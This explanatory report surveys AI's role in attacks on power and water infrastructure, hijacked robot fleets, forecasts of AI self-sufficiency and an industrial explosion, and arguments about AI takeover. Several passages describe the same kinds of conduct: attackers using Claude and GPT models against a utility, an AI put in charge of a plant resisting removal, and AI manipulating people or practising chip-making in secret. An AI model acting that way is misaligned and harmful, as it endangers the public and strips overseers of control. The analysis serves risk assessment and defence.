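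The three best models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Three other frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the lower-scoring models lacked ability or refused more often.

Frenos also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. The best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. An attacker can ask more than once, and if attempts were independent, five at the 36.2% rate would produce at least one working plan 89% of the time (1 − 0.638⁵ ≈ 0.89). Real attempts are not independent, because a model may solve some problems every time and others never. The attacker would also need a way to tell which plans work, and trying them on a real plant might alert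 its staff.

The study measured only planning. A real attacker would have to discover much of what Frenos supplied and then carry out the plan. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have.

### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented real case began as an ordinary data theft. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 of the files involved, mostly AI-written attack scripts, according to its *AI in the Breach*. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data. OpenAI said it had banned the accounts, according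 to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

Claude noticed a gateway connected to the utility's operational systems and identified it as a critical target, although the attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment. The attacker then told Claude to break in. It tried to guess the password but failed because the utility had chosen its passwords well. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational systems, and the AI invented no new industrial attack methods, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

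The password attack failed, but Dragos considers the case important because the attacker "had no meaningful OT knowledge" and the AI supplied it. Far more criminals know how to break into office networks than understand industrial equipment. If AI leads even a small share of them to target that equipment, attacks on plants could become much more common without any attacker becoming more skilled.

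Other attackers have deliberately searched for controllers. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that hackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in American factories and in energy and water systems. The agencies said the hackers were probably learning how the sites worked so they could disrupt them later. A summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

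Official warnings became more frequent in the autumn. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available program that uses language-model agents to automate break-ins. Attackers had used it against energy companies and manufacturers, among others, and in some cases had gained high-level access in under three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). At the end of the month, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" involving such programs, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. The agency stressed that the programs make attacks faster and more numerous but use the same methods and exploit the same weaknesses as before.

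On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, but it named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The announcement uses the term "super intelligence" for ordinary AI because a presidential order requires it, so the wording is not evidence of an unusually powerful system. These warnings also do not establish that AI has reached physical controls, because an attack on a power company's email counts as an attack on critical infrastructure even if the turbines are on a separate network.

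Physical damage has come from attacks with no confirmed link to AI. In the six months before Booz Allen's tests became public, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in the United Kingdom for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. AI may still have played a part, because an attacker who asks a chatbot how a pump works leaves no sign of it at the plant. Dragos could describe AI's role in Monterrey because it had the attacker's files.

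### Disrupting, running and holding a plant

An intruder who gains access to the controller of a town's water tank only has to make the tank overflow or run dry once to disrupt the supply. Running the tank means keeping the water at whatever level the intruder wants, day after day, while demand changes and parts wear out. To keep control of the tank, the intruder would have to continue doing this after staff noticed and went to turn the valve by hand.

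Disruption is the easiest goal for an attacker. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password of a control screen and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. Hammer also describes a 2020 attack in which criminals encrypted the screens at an American gas company, which shut down operations even though the attackers never reached the controllers. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) points out that industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt production. Safety systems don't prevent this kind of harm, because they work by stopping a dangerous process, and an attacker who wants the plant to stop can exploit that.

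Destroying equipment takes more knowledge of the process than sending it commands. In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder at an Israeli food producer opened refrigeration valves, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and wrecked them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants did no such damage, because a programming error made it delete itself and its author had never finished the code that would operate the valves. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know which command will break the machine. Language models can explain refrigeration to anyone, so this obstacle is weakening.

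Running a plant requires much more of the same knowledge, including facts that appear in no manual. Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, spent months learning how Ukrainian substations' control systems worked just to trip circuit breakers in October 2022, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The engineers at Yokkaichi had the owner's full cooperation and still needed months of supervised trials before their AI took over two valves. A stronger AI might learn faster, but it can learn some of what it needs to know, such as how a worn pump behaves, only by watching that pump.

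An intruder who wants to watch a plant for months has to stay hidden. Current AI attack programs are poorly suited to this because they sacrifice stealth for speed, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). This is probably temporary, since nothing prevents an AI from working slowly, and it would not get bored. In 2024, US agencies reported that human hackers from a Chinese state group had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The most serious industrial attackers of 2025 also stood out for their patience and their understanding of processes, according to SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*.

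### When the owners try to take it back

Keeping control of a plant is the hardest step because the owners can take physical actions that software cannot prevent. In November 2023, hackers took over the controller of a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. US rules require gas pipeline companies to rehearse a similar fallback. An intruder at an Israeli food plant changed the controller's password and locked the operators out. This delayed the operators but did not give the intruder a working plant. The machinery was wrecked, and engineers were still able to rebuild it.

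Staff can shut a system down only if they know something is wrong and can agree to act. The security researcher Florian Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline may take an hour. If an alarm had sounded the moment the model in Booz Allen's test breached the outer defences, and staff had taken an hour to decide, the model would have had about 44 minutes in the control zone, which is ample time to do damage but not to entrench itself.

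Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically. A plant should usually do this by cutting the network connection rather than the power, since some processes are dangerous to stop. The local controllers would then keep running their existing programs. This works only if the intruder has not already changed those programs, so the plant also needs clean copies and someone who can load them.

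An intruder might try to keep control of a plant by threatening to wreck the equipment if anyone cuts the intruder's connection. The threat is weak if mechanical safeguards would prevent the damage or staff can cut the connection before the intruder can act. It is stronger if the plant has no manual controls or nobody there remembers how to use them.

An AI that the owners have already put in charge has most of what an intruder lacks, including knowledge of the process, permanent and legitimate access, and staff who are used to leaving it alone. For such an AI, the difficult part of a takeover would be getting beyond its assigned limits and resisting removal. A working manual fallback therefore defends against both outside attackers and the plant's own AI.

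### Many robots with one flaw

Hijacked robots could be harder for their owners to find than a hijacked plant, because robots can move. Thousands may also run the same software, so an adversary might capture them together. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones as well as humanoids, may come to be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The adversary could be a hostile state or an AI acting on its own, and it would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

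They argue that robots of the same kind share software, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in all of them. A hijacked general-purpose robot can also do many kinds of harm, whereas a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do very little. Finally, AGI could direct a large number of captured robots at once, which would take a human attacker many operators. In their worst case, drones and vehicles attack fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services. Repairs would be slow if robots had by then replaced many of the people who knew how to make them.

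Researchers have already found a flaw of the kind that worries RAND. Several models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including humanoids and robot dogs, had the same weakness in their wireless set-up. According to Recorded Future (2026), an attacker within radio range could gain full control of a robot, and the attack could then spread to others nearby. The need for proximity would have slowed such an attack, but it would not limit a corrupted update from the manufacturer.

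Humanoid robots are mostly a future danger. Relatively few do real work yet, and their batteries run down within hours, so an adversary would also have to control the chargers to keep using them for longer. Cars and drones are a more immediate concern because there are many more of them, and a car can do serious harm in a few minutes.

### What would RAND's proposals cost?

Vermeer and colleagues want manufacturers to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never needs to grip anything should have no hands, and one that works around frail people should be slow and weak. These limits protect people even if every software defence fails, because a hacker cannot add hardware that a robot lacks. However, a buyer would need several specialised machines instead of one general one, and factories are buying humanoids because a general machine can switch between jobs.

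They also propose compulsory security measures. Robots might accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and ignore all wireless signals except those from approved controllers. People would have an encrypted channel for steering a malfunctioning robot to safety, but anyone who stole its keys could use it too. Blocking other wireless signals would rule out robots that depend on a large model in the cloud, such as those that GPT-6 Astra can direct.

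Allowing updates only through a cable would stop a hacker from hijacking a robot in the street, but it wouldn't stop a corrupted update from the manufacturer. If 10,000 robots update while charging each day, all of them could have the bad update within a day. Sending each update to 1% of the fleet first would limit an obvious fault to 100 robots. A hostile update could get past this check by doing nothing until every robot had it.

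The strictest proposals are bans. Vermeer and colleagues would prohibit AGI in the software that controls mobile robots and use narrower AI instead. They would also ban armed, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian use. Robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough computing power to run AGI on board might need to be banned from some sensitive places. Limiting onboard computing power helps only alongside the wireless restrictions, since a robot with a fast connection can be controlled by an AI running in a data centre.

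The paper acknowledges that broad restrictions would be difficult to adopt and enforce. Governments would have to agree that the risk justifies the lost income, inspectors could not easily check millions of machines, and companies might obey the letter of a ban while defeating its purpose. The paper finds few if any broad restrictions that would not harm competitiveness. An American ban would also have little effect on robots built and used elsewhere, and Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. Rules on updates and emergency shutdown look like the best value, because they leave the robot's useful abilities intact and the safeguards they require cost much less to build in now than to add to millions of machines later.

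### What defenders gain from AI

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used Claude Sonnet 4 to reconstruct cyberattacks against a realistic model of a water treatment plant. They estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. At that speed, a defender can change the plant's security and repeat the attack the same day to see whether the change worked. When one of the tools the laboratory had built for the model failed, the model found another way to complete the step, which an attacker's model could also do.

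AI also makes it affordable to protect rare equipment. If a town depends on a machine and only 12 of them exist, no security company can make money from a product designed for it. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security argues in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that AI agents can now produce tailored protection for such machines. Rarity used to provide some protection, since few attackers would spend months studying a system they could use only once. Wieczorek says the same work now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model.

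Defenders can also use decoys. Current attack programs hastily explore everything they can reach, so they are likely to touch decoys that a careful human would avoid. Booz Allen reports that countermeasures it sells reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests. Attackers will presumably adapt once decoys are common.

Defenders face a delay that attackers do not. A model may find a flaw in a controller within minutes, but installing the fix can mean stopping the plant, and a faulty fix could interrupt a service people depend on. Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision to install a fix, and Wieczorek considers this a human problem that AI will not solve.

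Much of the most useful security work needs no AI. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were breaking basic security rules, for example by never changing default passwords. Changing a password costs almost nothing, but following Roth's advice to remove every connection that people don't strictly need is more expensive, because owners installed many of those connections to save labour. Hammer notes that remote access lets a crew of two run a plant that used to need six.

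## Could AI keep power plants, mines and chip factories running without people?

No AI system can keep power plants, mines and chip factories running without people today. Robots have begun to plug in cables and drill floors in data centres, but people still operate or repair nearly everything AI needs, from quartz mines to power lines. Some researchers expect that to change within ten years, while others expect it to take half a century. They disagree mainly about how long robots last, how many odd jobs will still need people, and whether anyone will pay to automate the last of those jobs.

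### Self-sufficiency and three thresholds

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population. It includes AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people disagree about whether AI has already reached it.

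AI that could run every power station would not meet the definition of self-sufficiency while people still ran them, because it would be in trouble if those people died. Self-sufficiency would therefore most likely follow a long series of handovers from people to AI, although Cotra notes that AI might also manipulate or coerce people into building what it needs.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, adds three thresholds for any sector of the economy. Suppose a copper mine produces 100 tonnes a day with people and AI working together:

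| Stage | Tonnes a day without people | Tonnes a day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 95 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 70 |
| Parity | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

AI reaches adequacy when the machines can produce something without people, however little. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer. The share of output lost without the AI and the share lost without the people needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

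Adequacy in chip-making would not be enough for self-sufficiency. If 1,000 chips wore out each day and machines could make only 900 without human help, the AI population would shrink. It would also be hard to tell when a sector had reached adequacy, because no owner would hand a mine to machines that could barely run it.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories and power. She expects research to reach them first. AI systems that had taken over research could produce successors that learn physical skills from far less data. Production would follow as companies built enough machines for these successors to operate.

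### What one data centre needs

From day to day, a data centre needs electricity, cooling and someone to deal with faults. Cooling a very large one can take millions of gallons of water a day, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). Much of the manual work is simple, such as restarting a server or replacing a cable. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes a finger-like device that presses power buttons, two-armed robots that handle cables under human supervision, and an arm on a lift that reseats components. Workers complain that the robots spend too long charging. According to Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, other sites use robot dogs to find leaks and overheating equipment, but the dogs only alert the staff.

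AI data centres employ few people, typically 15 to 300 each, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta's very large Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 1,000 permanent jobs.

Over a year, parts wear out. Suppose the building holds 100,000 AI chips and 5% of them fail annually, or about 14 a day. If nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. Chip failures alone would weaken the AI slowly, but a broken cooling pump or transformer could stop the whole building within minutes. Spare parts would postpone the problem only if something could install them.

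The electricity supply also needs people. Crews inspect turbines, repair pipelines, replace transformers and cut back trees. Untrimmed trees helped cause the 2003 North American blackout. A data centre with its own gas plant still depends on people elsewhere to extract and pump the gas.

Over a decade, the owners will probably replace most of the chips. An AI population that had to make the replacements itself would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto them with lithography machines. Those machines need lenses, lasers and pumps from specialised suppliers, and the suppliers need machine tools, which need parts of their own. To grow, the AI population would also need new data centres, and CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* points out that wiring and cooling a data centre requires electricians, pipefitters and welders.

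Robots already do a few jobs along this chain. Fast Company's *This simple robot could drastically speed up data center construction* describes machines that have drilled more than 90,000 holes in data-centre floors. Three or four of them can finish a job in days that takes workers up to two months. Their accuracy was 99.97%, which would leave about 27 bad holes in 90,000 for someone to fix.

Assembling the servers is harder. NVIDIA and Foxconn trained robots to build test units for AI servers. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that the robots installed a power bar correctly more than 95% of the time, against a target of 99.5%. They took 160 seconds to plug in four cables, against a target of 72. NVIDIA doesn't consider the technology ready for mass use.

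### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could do without all these people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

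Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Lee stresses the limits of the hardware, especially hands and their poor sense of touch.

If a person can do a job by remotely controlling a robot and watching through its cameras, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the AI is missing. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He adds that amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch, though many of them also have a working hand.

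A recent experiment also favours Cotra. NVIDIA let AI coding agents write and improve the control programs for real robot arms, which learned to push graphics cards into their slots. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*, the robots succeeded on 99% of difficult tasks when they had up to eight attempts at each step. That measure is generous, since a robot that succeeded on only 44% of attempts would also reach 99% within eight if the attempts were independent. Still, the arms got better at the job because their software improved.

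Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment around them, for example with bigger knobs, so durability is a better argument for him than dexterity.

A human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Six years before the debate, Lee saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to spread everywhere. They have spread much more slowly, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

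Frequent breakdowns would not necessarily prevent self-sufficiency. What matters is how much of the robots' labour goes into repairing robots:

share of labour spent on repairs = hours of labour per repair ÷ hours worked between repairs

If a robot works 160 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 16 hours of robot labour, including making the part, repairs use up 10% of the labour. If each repair took 160 hours, the robots could do nothing but repair one another. Robots that broke down weekly might be good enough to keep an AI population going, even if they were terrible products. But companies would have to buy millions of robots before that population could exist, and they won't buy terrible products. Frequent breakdowns are therefore a strong reason to expect self-sufficiency to be delayed, but give little reason to rule it out.

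**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. He argues that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra answers that chip companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, and that a capable enough AI could also rediscover it by reading the textbooks and experimenting. The first answer is stronger. A wafer can spend about three months in an advanced factory, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips would learn slowly however intelligent it was, though it could run many experiments at once and measure wafers along the way. An AI that had worked beside the engineers for years would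 have much less to rediscover. Lee's thought experiment is frightening because the experts vanish before anyone has learned from them, but Cotra forecasts that AI will learn from them first.

Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs, with a person nearby to do the rest. A worker who climbs a pole to replace a cable can't also free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile.

Suppose 10,000 sites each need one hour of human help a week. That adds up to 250 full-time jobs, but if the help can't wait for someone to travel, each site needs its own person, which takes 10,000 people before allowing for night shifts. Lee thinks a modern economy could need tens of millions of people, even with an AI giving all the instructions through earpieces. Cotra also guesses tens of millions for today, but thinks thousands might eventually be enough, because general-purpose robots would learn many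 odd jobs from the same broad training, much as language models learned both essay-writing and coding.

This is Lee's best argument. A specialised robot for each odd job would rarely pay for itself, so self-sufficiency probably depends on general-purpose robots. So far, these have done well mainly at repetitive tasks in prepared workplaces.

**Profit.** Cotra expects companies to automate chip-making as soon as they can, because demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can supply. The industry has the money to do so. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that a chip factory costs little compared with what customers already pay for AI hardware. Lee asks whether replacing the staff would make the factory faster. If it wouldn't, the owner saves only their wages.

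Replacing all 1,000 permanent workers at Hyperion would save only $150 million a year if each cost $150,000 a year, or 0.3% of the site's $50 billion cost. The incentive to automate is much greater where a shortage of workers delays construction, since idle chips are expensive. The pursuit of profit should therefore lead to extensive automation, but owners have little reason to replace the last few workers, which would be necessary for AI to be self-sufficient.

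Past automation has been slow. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, though they measured this with an AI research tool and plan to improve the measurement. At that rate, 82% of today's human tasks would still need people after ten years. Reducing that share to 1% in ten years would require automating 37% of the remaining tasks each year.

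Cotra's forecast requires a break with that history, which rapid progress in AI makes plausible. Lee bases his forecast on products such as self-driving cars, which human engineers developed. His 10% for the next twenty years seems too low if AI takes over much of the engineering. But Cotra's ten years must be enough for even the slowest link in the chain.

### An industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines how fast the physical economy could grow once AI can do people's work. Forethought describes three stages and calls its analysis rough.

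In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras and sensors, advises each person and coordinates whole factories. Forethought estimates a total gain of about 10×, rounded from 12×, by multiplying the gains from more productive workers (2×), better-run organisations (3×) and office staff moving into manual work (2×).

The middle factor looks high. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, cites data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of such differences comes from things AI could copy, such as good management. That would make the gain about 1.2× and the total closer to 5 than 10, although the two sources measure productivity differently.

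In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. They would do this through a network of factories that makes the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, rather than by each robot copying itself. Forethought estimates, by two methods, that the number of robots could then double in about a year.

The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

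doubling time ≈ 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought then assumes that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which cuts this to roughly six months to a year. The calculation leaves out wages, which make up about half the cost of new equipment, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that.

The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, at twice the average pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots multiplying at that speed would need new factories within weeks, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that estimate because cheap AI would replace the office and engineering work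 included in the robot's price.

Both calculations depend heavily on assumptions about AI. Without the gain from AI management, the first calculation gives two years. Forethought's appendix suggests "a few years" for the first doublings. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The third stage replaces large machines with very small ones, which can be faster to build. Bacteria can double in hours and fruit flies in days, and Forethought takes this as evidence that machines could eventually double in days or weeks. Cotra thinks AI might even become self-sufficient this way, by inventing tiny self-copying machines before ordinary robots are good enough. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. No experiment so far comes close enough to settle this, so forecasts for the third stage are far more speculative than those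 for the second.

### Binder's estimate from industry data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, published a more detailed estimate in August 2026. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, making steel takes ore and electricity, and generating electricity takes turbines, which contain steel. He also used tables that list the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

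From these, Binder calculated how fast the economy could expand if machines did all the work and every surplus product went into building more capacity. Suppose an economy has equipment worth $100 and, after replacing whatever wears out, makes another $70 worth each year. Its growth rate *g* is 0.7 a year. Since new equipment also starts producing,

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year

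Today's economy can't grow like this because it would run out of workers for the new factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds realistic costs one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
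|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's main estimate, a doubling roughly every year, agrees with Forethought's. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because both estimates compare industry's output with the equipment it uses, and both assume that AI and robots can do every necessary job. Binder's series acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. His estimate therefore can't settle the debate between Cotra and Lee, because it assumes full automation and they disagree about whether that will be reached.

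The economy would also have to change before it could grow so quickly. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output now but 17% in the fastest-growing version of the economy. In the second part of the series, electricity output first doubles in about four years, then again in roughly two more. In the third part, Binder finds that cheaper, less durable equipment and older production methods might cut later doublings to four to eight months. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers but less machinery, which is an advantage when robot workers are cheap.

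### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Going from 50,000 to 100 million means multiplying by 2,000. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, that takes 11 doublings:

- 11 years at one doubling a year
- 5.5 years at two doublings a year
- 66 years at one doubling every six years, the pace of the most recent doubling for robots of all kinds

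The starting number of humanoids makes little difference to the timeline. An industry body in China counted more than 40,000 shipped from that country in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as other estimates, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). If that count is right, the world is one doubling further along, which shortens the timeline by a year if the number doubles every year, or by six months if it doubles every six months.

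Both of the faster paces would be hard to sustain. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that humanoid output doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and publicity. Research firm Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). At that rate, output would double every 16 months, and 11 doublings would take more than 14 years.

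Denain and Rivière found that the tightest limit on building humanoid robots is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's current output would supply only about 500,000 robots a year, even if no reducers went to other uses. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

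Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become really useful, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, building 100 million would take another ten years unless production kept growing. These figures assume that people run the factories, so production could speed up later if robots helped to build robots.

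An automated economy would use robot arms, driverless trucks and excavators as well as humanoids, so it could need far fewer than 100 million humanoids. It could also need more, and going from 100 million to a billion would take between three and four doublings.

### What could slow it down?

Shortages of **materials** seem unlikely to stop growth for long. Mining accounts for only about 1% of US output, so even much more expensive ore has a small effect in Binder's model. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use most of the remaining oil. Shortages can still cause delays, and the IMF reports that prices for many metals that data centres need have already spiked.

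Energy is a more serious constraint. Electricity is the slowest important sector to double because power stations are expensive and slow to build. If solar panels and batteries replaced fossil fuels, Binder's doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 18, not counting construction delays or consumption. That calculation includes only four hours of battery storage. In the discussion of his first part, Binder agrees with a reader that four hours is not enough, so the doubling time with solar is probably longer.

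**Chips** may be another weak point. A reader of the same post argued that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips need too small a share of the economy's equipment to do that, but admitted that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. A table of purchases also omits tacit knowledge and the number of years a new factory takes to produce good chips.

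**Permits and politics** could slow growth anywhere. Binder argues that stopping growth everywhere would be very difficult, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. But governments do sometimes give up cheap robots. In July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). China can keep building them, which supports Binder's view that one country's refusal isn't enough, but the ban cuts American buyers off from some of the largest manufacturers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of nine objections, found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still advised against high confidence in explosive growth, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments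 will regulate.

**Jobs that still need people** would cap output. In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. If machines did 19 out of 20 tasks instantly and people had to do the last, output could rise at most 20-fold, and only once everyone had moved to that task. Binder accepts this limit but thinks it leaves plenty of room for growth, since an economy 20 times larger would probably find a way to automate the last task too.

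That is a good answer about growth, provided people can learn the remaining job and live where it needs doing. It doesn't work for self-sufficiency, because with no people left, one essential task that machines can't do would eventually stop the whole chain. An economy could therefore go through most of an industrial explosion while its AI still depended on people to keep running.

### What would tell the forecasts apart?

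Cotra and Lee would both track the number of humanoids and what they can do, with Cotra paying particular attention to hands and Lee to cost and repairs. Cotra would count any automation of the chain as progress, including automation by specialised machines, whereas Lee thinks people will remain essential for the last few percent of the work if robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids.

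Robot counts alone won't soon show whether AI is on track to be self-sufficient by 2036. If self-sufficiency that year required 100 million humanoids, output would have to reach roughly 490,000 in 2029. Smart Analytics Global's slower forecast implies about 290,000 in 2029. The gap between those figures is smaller than the gap between current counts of the same robots.

Repair records would be more informative. Lee's argument would be hard to defend if ordinary commercial robots worked for thousands of hours between breakdowns and other robots did most of the repairs. Cotra's forecast would look too early if, by 2030, robots could do most maintenance jobs when people controlled them remotely but the same robots still could not when AI controlled them.

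The most direct evidence would be a count of the people AI depends on. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and record how many workers it needs each year. A practical version would be to keep people out of a data centre, a power station or a chip factory for a month and see what fails. A data centre will probably be the first to pass. A chip factory that passed would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's view, especially if the machines had repaired something that broke during the month.

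## Does an AI takeover depend on controlling machines?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations and make the chips it needs. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction in the near future, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover, because an AI in charge could leave people alive and have them do the physical work. People may also give AI control of so many machines, for ordinary business reasons, that taking them back would do too much harm.

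### The argument from dependence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. An essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, answers that the AI would then be doomed as well. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply and maintain.
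2. If those people died or stopped working, the AI would eventually stop too.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
4. Until machines can replace those people, such an AI would therefore defeat itself by killing them.

The essay estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. Like Lee, it stresses that much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is unwritten. An AI might learn the work, but relying on its skills before testing them would put its future at risk. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than one lying about its goals. That is true of secret practice, but a chip company might train an AI to run its factory and announce the results as a success.

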